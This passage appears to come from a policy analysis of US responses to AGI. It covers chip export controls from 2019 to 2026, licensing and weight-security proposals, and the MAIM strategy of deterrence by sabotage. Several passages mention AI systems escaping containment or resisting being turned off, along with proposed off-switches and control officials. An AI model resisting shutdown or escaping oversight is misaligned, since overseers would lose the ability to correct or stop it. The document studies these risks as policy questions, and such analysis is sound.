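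The two specific actions in the AGI recommendation are old procurement tools. The commissioners had already proposed long-term funding and emergency production powers for other problems, although those proposals match the AGI recommendation only loosely. Military aid for Taiwan is not a contract with a cloud company, and in 2022 the commissioners cited the Defense Production Act for drug ingredients without requesting a particular rating. They made similar proposals again in 2025, recommending that federal agencies make binding multiyear commitments to buy products made with biotechnology and that "industrial mobilization authorities" be expanded to protect supply chains. The commissioners propose these tools wherever they see a dangerous dependence on China, much as Kingdon describes policy proposals that already exist before a suitable problem appears.

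The commission evidently had a habit of comparing its proposals to famous government projects, and it had used the Manhattan Project comparison before applying it to AGI. In 2020, during the Covid pandemic, it asked Congress to consider a "Manhattan Project"-like effort to secure the supply of essential drugs and medical equipment. A year later, it proposed a program modeled on the Human Genome Project to sequence the genes of nonhuman species.

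The goal of acquiring AGI was new. The lists from 2016 to 2023 contain no recommendation that the government acquire any AI system, let alone one that surpasses every human mind. The drug project was supposed to secure a supply of products that companies already knew how to make, while the AGI program was supposed to obtain something that did not exist. A DX rating for AI equipment and multiyear contracts with data center companies would work the same way for ordinary AI, but a program "racing to and acquiring" ordinary AI would make no sense, because the government could already buy it.

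In 2024, the commission proposed a race only for AGI. For biotechnology and quantum computing, the same commissioners, with the same view of China, asked for federal investment at every stage from basic research to the market. In 2025, they gave quantum computing its own deadline and warned of irreversible consequences without mentioning AGI, which suggests that the AGI framing did not cause the earlier difference. The commissioners seem to recommend a crash program when they believe that the first country to master a technology will keep its lead, as they believed about AGI in 2024.

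## Chip export controls from 2019 to 2026

The U.S.-China Commission's AGI program appeared on only one year's list, but reports from both before and after the AGI framing recommend keeping chip technology from China. The government acted on that advice several times and published a justification each time. Readers can use the dates and justifications to check whether the policy grew when the AGI framing arrived or earlier.

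Calls for stricter chip export controls were already familiar by 2021. In January 2017, a White House panel of semiconductor experts urged Congress to work with allies on stricter controls, according to Electronic Design's *Warning against China, White House Report Urges Faster Chip Innovation* (2017). In 2019, under American diplomatic pressure, the Dutch government did not renew the license that let the Dutch manufacturer ASML export its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, according to van Gerven, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*.

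### The equipment on the AI Commission's list

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and in 2021 no other company made them. Older machines, called immersion tools, use an argon fluoride (ArF) laser and put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Skilled manufacturers can still make quite advanced chips on them by printing each layer several times.

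The AI Commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips. A generation is roughly the step from what the industry calls 5-nanometer chips to 3-nanometer ones. Chapter 14 of its report was meant to slow China down, and Chapter 13 to speed up American industry with a refundable investment tax credit and money to develop equipment for the 3-nanometer generation and beyond. Congress later subsidized chip plants through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

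NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a common policy of "presumptive denial" for licenses to export EUV and ArF immersion machines to China. It focused on equipment that could make chips at 16 nanometers and below, and also called for restricting specialized parts for EUV machines, such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. If existing controls had not slowed China, the report said, Washington could consider restricting other equipment that only allied companies made, such as atomic layer etching tools.

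The commissioners expected these controls to make it hard for China to develop advanced chip plants. They also expected the controls to hurt its older plants by making equipment harder to repair. Their ultimate purpose, as stated in NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, was to keep competitors from AI capabilities that would give them "strategic or military advantages".

They favored controls on chipmaking equipment over controls on software or chips because they doubted that anyone could control algorithms and thought sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly hurt American chipmakers. Equipment was a narrower target, and China depended heavily on foreign suppliers for it. China accounted for 29% of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest or most sophisticated equipment makers was Chinese.

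The Commission also made one proposal about AI chips themselves, this time to prevent human rights abuses. Companies selling very powerful chips to China would have to certify that buyers would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance, and report to the Commerce Department every quarter what they had sold, how many and to whom. NSCAI conceded that such rules would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology.

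The commissioners were also impatient with the Commerce Department. A 2018 law required it to identify emerging technologies that needed export controls, but it had not named any by March 2021. Its committee of outside technical experts did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020.

### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went well beyond the Commission's advice. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rules, sets out the thresholds. Exporters now needed a license to send China:

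- AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, if they also passed a test of processing speed
- items for a supercomputer, which BIS defined as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet
- items for plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

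The data-exchange limit mattered because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share results. Wilse-Samson notes in *Chapter 4* that the rule stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100, the leading chips for training such models, to China. BIS also extended its authority to many foreign-made chips that depended on American technology, and it required Americans to get a license before helping China's advanced chip plants. It would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned plants and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals.

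The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and human rights reasons for its 2022 chip export controls, none of which depended on AGI. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says that China used the restricted technologies to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites the bureau's concern that supercomputers and AI would improve China's data analysis, including for military purposes.

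The 16-nanometer threshold matches the Commission's, but BIS stopped the sale of the best AI chips, whereas the Commission had asked only for certificates and sales reports on AI chips. BIS also went ahead after briefing its allies, instead of acting jointly with the Netherlands and Japan as the Commission had wanted.

The goal also became more ambitious than the Commission's. Covington traces the new approach to a September 16 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

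OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost eight weeks after the controls, so the biggest expansion of the Commission's chip advice cannot have been a response to ChatGPT or to the AGI reports that followed. Some officials may have had very powerful future AI in mind when they worked on the controls, without writing about it or calling it AGI. Jason Matheny, one of the AI commissioners, worked on technology policy in the White House in 2021 and 2022 before leaving to run RAND.

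### Chips as the raw material for AGI

AI models became more prominent in the official reasoning a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) repeated the earlier concerns about weapons and surveillance, and added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of both. It extended the licensing rules to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operated.

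The controls were still meant to hold back China's armed forces, though ChatGPT may have drawn attention to AI models. BIS defended acting quickly in 2022, telling critics that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment.

SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023), published a month later, gives a mixture of reasons. It attributes the previous decade's progress in AI to advances in computing, but its examples of why the United States must lead are predicting extreme weather, managing nuclear weapons and developing treatments for diseases such as Covid.

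By 2024, some writers were treating chips mainly as a means of building AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by extrapolating from growth in the computing power used to train models and from improvements in algorithms. On this view, the country with the most advanced chips has the best chance of building AGI first. The attention to data centers and hardware designs in SCSP's January 2025 memo fits this view.

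The AI Commission had already made part of this argument in 2021, when it wrote that hardware controls could constrain a rival's AI. AGI changes the value of a delay. For ordinary military purposes, a two-year lead is useful while it lasts, and the leader must keep renewing it. But if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, a two-year delay could decide which country that is.

How soon someone expects AGI should also affect which export controls they prioritize. Equipment controls take years to weaken a chip industry, while a ban on chip sales can affect the next model a company trains. Someone who expects AGI within three years should therefore care more about controls on chips than on lithography equipment. The US government made that shift in October 2022 but gave other reasons for it.

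### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, the month of SCSP's memo, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide and created controls on the weights of closed AI models (those whose developers do not publish the weights), according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The weight controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, roughly what 30,000 H100 chips could perform in 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

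Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) summarizes the official aim as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and large groups of chips. This aim doesn't depend on AGI, because a model that could help an enemy design a weapon or break into a network would be worth controlling even if it were poor at everything else.

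The AI Commission had warned that anyone who stole a trained model would essentially have the final product, but it recommended better cybersecurity at research institutions. The diffusion rule used export licenses to address the same danger. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, so it avoided the Commission's objection that algorithms were already widely available. The weight controls therefore count as redirected.

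The rule's requirements never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of them would have begun to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Companies and allied governments had objected to the rule's effects (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS formally rescinded it eighteen months after the announcement, which also eliminated the export category for model weights. That category was designed to protect American models, so its removal counts against the claim that the AGI framing made policymakers more protective of them.

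### Tracking chips and renting them out

An export license covers a particular sale, but the buyer can move the chips afterwards. In November 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have ended up in China. If the government could check where chips are, it would not have to rely on paperwork and tips.

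One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in Shanghai.

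The method locates a chip but doesn't identify who is using it. A smuggler can also keep the chip from responding, although inspectors would then know which chips to look for. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, so the government would need servers reasonably close to the data centers it wants to check.

In 2025, the U.S.-China Commission recommended using tracking technology to catch illegal diversion of chips. The AI Commission's quarterly sales reports were an earlier and weaker version of the idea. In 2021, the commissioners wrote that the reports would help with "tracking of chips". The reports were meant to expose buyers who used chips for human rights abuses. Preventing diversion is a broader purpose, but it does not depend on AGI either, since a government that restricts any chip for military reasons would want to know where it went.

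The U.S.-China Commission also proposed renting out the most powerful chips abroad instead of selling them. The AI Commission had proposed nothing similar. But the argument for renting is about keeping control of expensive equipment, and it applies whatever the customer does with the chips.

Chinese companies had already found that they could get around the controls by renting time in other countries on top Nvidia chips they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Renting out chips is therefore safer than selling them only if cloud companies know who their customers are.

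### The controls at the end of 2026

The government loosened one important control in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell China Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or less advanced chips. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, which the 2022 controls had kept out of China, and has more memory.

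Sellers must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and make sure that buyers guard against unauthorized remote use, according to the law firms Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and Pillsbury. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and BIS must still approve the licenses.

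Allowing H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AGI framing made chip policy stricter. It would be a strange choice for officials who thought that chips would determine who built AGI and that the winner would keep its lead. U.S. officials may have cared more about keeping foreign customers on American technology, which BIS describes as one of its aims.

Later in the year the government tightened other parts of the system. In May, BIS confirmed that its license requirements still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The withdrawal of the diffusion rule had left this unclear.

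A larger change followed on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat.

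BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar speed. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect ordinary commercial AI development, which is much smaller in scale than a crash program to build AGI.

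The published reasons are close to those of 2022. BIS wrote that Chinese companies could use the computing power for AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, conduct cyberattacks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. But the vocabulary is very different. The rule concerns "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" and "advanced SI models."

The new wording comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, in which President Trump directed that "Super Intelligence" replace "Artificial Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A footnote in the November rule explains the substitution. The substitution is close to an experiment in changing only the label, because changing "SI" back to "AI" in the rule would not change what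 exporters have to do. The order also means that a search of government documents for "superintelligence" now finds many that have nothing to do with AGI.

The Nvidia scandal better explains the timing. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of the company's links with Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the affair, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) also linked the rule to the scandal. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably begun drafting it before Huang stepped down. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

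Equipment remains the weakest part of the controls, although it was the AI Commission's main concern. The ban on EUV sales has held since 2019, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that Chinese chipmakers were using immersion tools to make chips "uncomfortably close to the cutting edge." SpaceWar reported that China's share of ASML's sales of these tools rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

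In June 2026, *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, recommended much the same remedy as the AI Commission. It estimates that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, the class that includes immersion tools, could print millions of high-end chips in 2026. To prevent this, AEI proposed controls based on what a tool can do, a presumption of denial for all of China, and limits on servicing the machines already there. The Commission had asked for presumptive denial in 2021 and had expected the difficulty of repairs to hurt Chinese plants. AEI probably made similar recommendations because governments had carried out only part of the Commission's. AEI's stated reason, protecting American leadership in AI, would apply with or without AGI.

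### When the advice changed

| Date | Measure or proposal | AI Commission's advice in 2021 | Main stated reason | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on equipment for advanced Chinese plants | Controls agreed with allies | Military use and human rights | Carried over |
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chip sales | Certificates and sales reports | Military use and human rights | Enlarged |
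| January 2025 | Licenses for closed model weights | Cybersecurity for trained models | Misuse by malicious actors | Redirected, then withdrawn |
| November 2025 | Location tracking | Quarterly sales reports | Diversion | Enlarged |
| November 2025 | Renting chips abroad in place of selling them | None | Control over customers' access | New |
| June 2026 | AEI's controls on older lithography tools | Presumptive denial for immersion tools | Leadership in AI | Carried over |
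| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers serving Chinese companies | None for cloud services | Military and intelligence use | Redirected |

Chip export controls expanded mostly before the AGI framing. The shift from reporting AI chip sales to stopping them and the goal of the largest possible lead both date from October 2022. Later changes mostly extended the controls to new items, such as model weights and rented computing power, after companies had found ways around the existing rules or built models worth protecting.

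The controls on model weights are the ones most likely to reflect the AGI framing, because they covered only very large models and appeared when AGI was becoming a common topic in Washington. But their stated purpose did not depend on AGI, and the government abandoned them within four months. In 2026 it also again made it possible to sell H200s to China, even as it adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI.

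## Recommendations that the earlier defense reports did not make

Unlike the chip controls, some of the later advice is hard to explain without the AGI framing, and it comes from authors who were not revising an earlier defense study. In 2024, Gladstone AI gave the State Department a plan to license AI developers. A year later, three authors proposed that the great powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects to deter a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Commission's sixteen chapters and RAND's 2019 review contain neither idea.

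### A regulator that could refuse permission

In November 2022, the State Department hired Gladstone, a four-person firm founded a year earlier, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines to avoid catastrophic AI risks* dates the start of the work to October. Either way, ChatGPT probably came too late to prompt the study.

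Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, defined AGI as AI that can outperform people in all economic and strategically relevant domains. They worried that someone would turn advanced AI into a weapon, or that a system would become capable enough to escape every attempt to contain it. Their plan has five parts:

- In the first one to three years, the executive branch would create an AI Observatory to follow the technology, impose interim safeguards on developers and control the supply chain for advanced AI.
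- Agencies would train their staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
- The government would pay for safety research, including work on keeping AGI under control, and publish safety and security standards.
- From about the fourth year, a new Frontier AI Systems Administration would write rules for AI developers and license their work. Congress would also define civil and criminal liability for harm and give officials emergency powers.
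- The United States would seek to write the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and would control the supply chain jointly with allies.

To decide who needs a license, Harris and colleagues proposed working backward from an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Their example is a regime that keeps this time at 18 months for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 computing operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, performs about 1.8 × 10^22 operations in 18 months, so training the model in that time would take about 1,100 of them. A regulator with this goal would want to know about anyone who has more than that. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing to a tenth, the number would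 fall to 110.

In *On the Gladstone Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, liked the plan's broad outline but found its computing thresholds too aggressive. A commenter writing for Gladstone replied that every threshold was only an example, because the field changes too quickly for a fixed number. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the examples as proposals anyway. Another reader pointed out that a legal limit on computing gives developers a reason to find ways to train dangerous models with less of it.

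A model that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen would be reason enough for licensing, even without a belief in AGI. But Gladstone's example would have covered models around the level of GPT-4, which few people considered a catastrophic danger. The AGI forecast affected the advice here, because the case for acting so early was that the companies expected to build AGI by the end of the decade or sooner and that ordinary lawmaking might be too slow.

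The idea of licensing AI systems came from outside defense institutions. The AI Commission wanted licenses too, but for exports. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by twenty-six researchers that covered only AI expected within about five years, suggested studying whether developers should offer risky systems only through a central service, where they could watch for abuse. This would have let developers decide who could use a system, but it would not have let the government stop them from building it. Government licensing reached a wide audience in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above some level of capability.

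TIME wrote that Gladstone's measures would "radically disrupt the AI industry". That is a fair description of the proposed regulator, but much of the rest was not new. The AI Commission had already asked for trained officials, technical standards and export controls agreed with allies.

### How hard the weights should be to steal

The AI Commission warned about model theft in 2021, before the AGI years. Jason Matheny, a commissioner who later became head of RAND, co-wrote a 2023 interim report on protecting model weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published the final study in 2024. It became the standard reference because people could use it to specify precisely how much security they wanted.

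Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The study matches them to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments, and defines five security levels. Three of them matter most in the later debate:

- SL3 should stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and disloyal employees.
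- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
- SL5 should stop those powers even when the theft is among their top priorities.

SL5 requires storing the weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication in the hardware itself and mathematically verifying key components.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote Gladstone's 2024 plan with one co-author, wanted SL5 for superintelligence. Their report *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists and a visit to an AI data center with former special forces soldiers. The visitors identified a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months, though the published text blacks out the method. An AI security expert told the brothers that SL4 would take at least 18 months to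 two years to achieve, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

Harris and Harris went beyond RAND's study because it covered theft but not attacks meant to destroy a data center. They argued that in a race, such an attack can also make theft easier, because developers who lose a secure data center must either stop or move the work somewhere less secure, where the weights are easier to steal. So they recommended remote sites, trusted components, and shielding against spies who reconstruct what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions. Staff would face continuous monitoring and hand over their personal phones for review. The National Security Agency would help companies secure their software, and the government would regularly brief them on threats.

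The brothers wrote that infrastructure spending would not be wasted even if superintelligence were decades away, since people would still want data centers, chips and power. This is a good argument for building the capacity but a weaker one for securing it. Isolated networks and searches of employees' phones slow research down, and a company selling an ordinary chatbot would gain little from them. Protection against criminals and terrorists makes sense without AGI, but SL5 is hard to justify unless control of the weights could determine which country dominates the others.

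Other researchers have since treated the problem as ordinary security engineering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first set of requirements for AI data centers at the highest security level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to developers' know-how. It identifies 44 ways to obtain this know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

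### A government project with brakes

The 2025 Gladstone study is more about how a national superintelligence project could work than whether to have one. Harris and Harris thought that to gain and keep a lead, the United States should delay China's progress and secure the American companies before pushing ahead. They argued that without security, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States. They considered defense alone hopeless and wanted an offensive counterintelligence team to disrupt rival projects from the start.

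The Department of Energy would supervise the project, and the companies' engineers would do most of the work. The brothers expected it to cost considerably more per year than the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Private investors would pay for the AI itself and receive some of the profits. The government would pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

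Their most distinctive advice concerns the danger from the project itself:

- Separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve the riskiest training runs.
- A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the head of the project.
- Someone would have the power to halt development after a serious security breach, or if the AI looked too hard to control.
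- A chain of command, partly modeled on the one for nuclear weapons, would keep any single person from using the system alone.
- Researchers who reported problems would have legal protection.

Neither the U.S.-China Commission's proposal for an AGI program nor SCSP's moonshots included any of these safeguards. The brothers included them because they took loss of control seriously. They had spoken with 12 current or former AI company researchers, whose estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence typically ranged from 10% to 80%. These estimates may be a good reason to install an off-switch, even though they are a poor forecast because they vary so widely and come from a dozen unnamed people.

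The Harris brothers reversed their position on diplomacy. In February 2024 they wanted an international agency and safeguards in international law. By April 2025 they reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that any agreement would need tamper-proof monitoring inside chips, which was still years away. They believed in AGI both times, so the AGI framing does not explain the reversal. By the second study, soldiers and spies had a larger part in the work, DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese companies were, and the brothers were no longer writing for diplomats.

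### Deterrence by sabotage, step by step

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) started from the same danger but reached a different answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt of SCSP and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

They expect the greatest danger when AI takes over AI research. If one system could do research as well as a leading scientist and 100 times as fast, ten thousand copies would do the work of a million scientists. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A country could use the result to dominate every other, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

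The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A government that wanted to stop a rival's project could take increasingly drastic steps:

1. **Espionage.** Its spies break into the developers' phones and office messages to learn what the project is doing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or recruited insiders corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that months of training produce a disappointing model. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.
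3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable the data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, and no longer try to hide that an attack has happened.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data center or its power supply.
5. **Wider conflict.** The government threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every government expects its rivals to take these steps, none should think a bid for dominance is worth spending hundreds of billions of dollars on. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already in roughly this position, and their recommendations are meant to keep it stable. Governments should tell each other what the steps are, improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles, and put large data centers far from cities. They should agree not to fortify those data centers, much as the United States and the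 Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Inspections would show which data centers only run ordinary services. The standoff would eventually give way to slow development of superintelligence under international supervision.

MAIM fails the deletion test more clearly than any other recommendation in the later reports, because no government would bomb a data center to prevent a modest improvement in chatbots. SCSP's attack options, which came two months earlier, are the closest precedent, but they were meant for AGI that an enemy had already turned against the United States. Under MAIM, governments would act before a rival finished its project, and American projects would be as exposed as Chinese ones.

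Much of the rest of the paper could have come from the AI Commission. It recommends domestic chip factories, secure drone supplies, human approval for the most serious military decisions and easier immigration for AI scientists. SCSP's memo left out immigration, but SCSP's founder co-wrote this paper, which includes it. That is further evidence that AGI was not the reason the memo dropped the subject. Before making most of these recommendations, Hendrycks and colleagues tell readers that the paper's main idea is complete.

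### Would the threats work?

Escalation is the most obvious worry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could lead to military conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed limiting this danger by favoring cyberattacks and moving data centers away from cities. They denied that they were advocating attacks, comparing themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison is only partly convincing, because they advise governments to expand their capacity for cyberattacks on AI projects.

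Another objection is that sabotage would only slow AI down. A developer can keep copies of the weights and rebuild, and *Against racing to AGI* considers a permanent halt implausible. This is consistent with MAIM's aim, which is to postpone superintelligence while governments work out how to inspect each other. But the delay is worth much less if the inspections never happen.

The threats also depend on data centers remaining vulnerable. If developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would still work, and governments would have to choose between accepting a rival's project and starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a large data center would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take several extra years, during which rivals could sabotage the construction. They also doubt that anyone can keep out a superpower's spies, though SL5 security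 is an attempt to do so. Within two months, two groups that both feared superintelligence gave the government incompatible advice, one to make data centers as hard to attack as possible and the other to leave them exposed to rival superpowers.

Secrecy also creates a problem that the paper does not fully resolve. Training runs often go wrong for no clear reason, the paper notes, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and one that mistakes an ordinary bug for sabotage may retaliate without cause. Telling each other in advance what steps they would take would help governments recognize real sabotage, but it could also make them more likely to blame a rival for a bug.

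The nuclear analogy is also weaker than the name suggests. Mutual destruction deterred an attack by threatening revenge, while MAIM requires a government to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A closer case, which the paper itself includes, is from the early 1960s, when American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Michael Mazarr's objection at RAND, that neither side would know enough to justify a war, applies here too.

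*Against racing to AGI* still calls deterrence promising because, unlike a race, it makes both sides slow down. Governments already use the proposal's early steps, espionage and quiet sabotage, against each other's weapons programs. The later steps are the least believable, because deterrence then depends on a threat that leaders might not want to carry out.

### One forecast and four policies

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt wrote with Hendrycks and Wang, rejects a Manhattan Project for AI, although Schmidt's own organization, SCSP, had effectively requested several in its January memo. The paper criticizes the U.S.-China Commission's proposal. It describes a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and open to attack, with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals, and argues that China would respond before the United States finished. This somewhat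 overstates the Commission's proposal, which specified no site and called for AGI, a lower goal than superintelligence. The paper's main objection, that China would respond, would still apply to any project that openly aimed at lasting dominance.

Schmidt may have changed his mind, or he may have left each document largely to his colleagues. The two documents differ mainly in what they expect from China. SCSP worried that China would reach AGI first and wrote as if the United States could win by moving faster. The March paper assumes that China would sabotage an American project that was close to succeeding. Harris and Harris also expected Chinese sabotage and concluded that the United States should harden its data centers and disrupt Chinese projects first.

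The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wrote the 2020 comment to the AI Commission, gave a fourth answer that same month. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) asked President Trump for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control and for a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI. Van Beek put this under a heading about protecting the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI, which was a shrewd way to present a pause to an administration that wanted to win.

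People who agreed that superintelligence might come soon variously recommended racing to build it, racing under tight security, threatening anyone who raced, and stopping. Their beliefs about China and about controlling AI explain these differences better than the AGI framing does. The framing did make all four positions worth arguing about. For example, nobody would have proposed a moratorium on the narrower military AI of 2019, such as software for sorting drone footage.

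### Testing, emergency plans and their origins

The table lists the recommendations that appear to be new, the premise behind each, and an earlier version of each idea, often from a source other than a defense report.

| Recommendation | Main premise | Sensible without AGI? | Earlier version | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for large AI developers | Bigger models will become dangerous | Partly | Altman's Senate testimony, 2023 | New |
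| Liability for harm from AI | Companies spend too little on safety | Yes | Liability rules in the nuclear industry | New |
| Government tests of private models | AI could help amateurs make weapons | Yes | Tests of military AI, 2019 and 2021 | Redirected |
| Security against terrorists and insiders | Thieves could misuse a model | Yes | AI Commission on theft, 2021 | Redirected |
| SL5 security | The best model decides who dominates | Hardly | Security for secret weapons programs | Redirected, much stricter |
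| Deterrence by sabotage | One country could dominate all others or lose control | No | Plans for strikes on nuclear programs | New |
| Plans for loss of control | An AI system might resist being turned off | Partly | Danzig, 2018 | New |
| International AI Agency | A race to AGI could end in war or accidents | Partly | The International Atomic Energy Agency | New |

Testing is the clearest case of an old recommendation applied to something new. RAND's 2019 team and the AI Commission had wanted better testing of AI that the Pentagon would buy and use. *Malicious Use* had also proposed in 2018 that expert teams attack AI systems to find their flaws, as computer security firms do. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted mandatory government tests of companies' models to see whether the safeguards stop people from using them to make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. They argued that the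 government has to be involved because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

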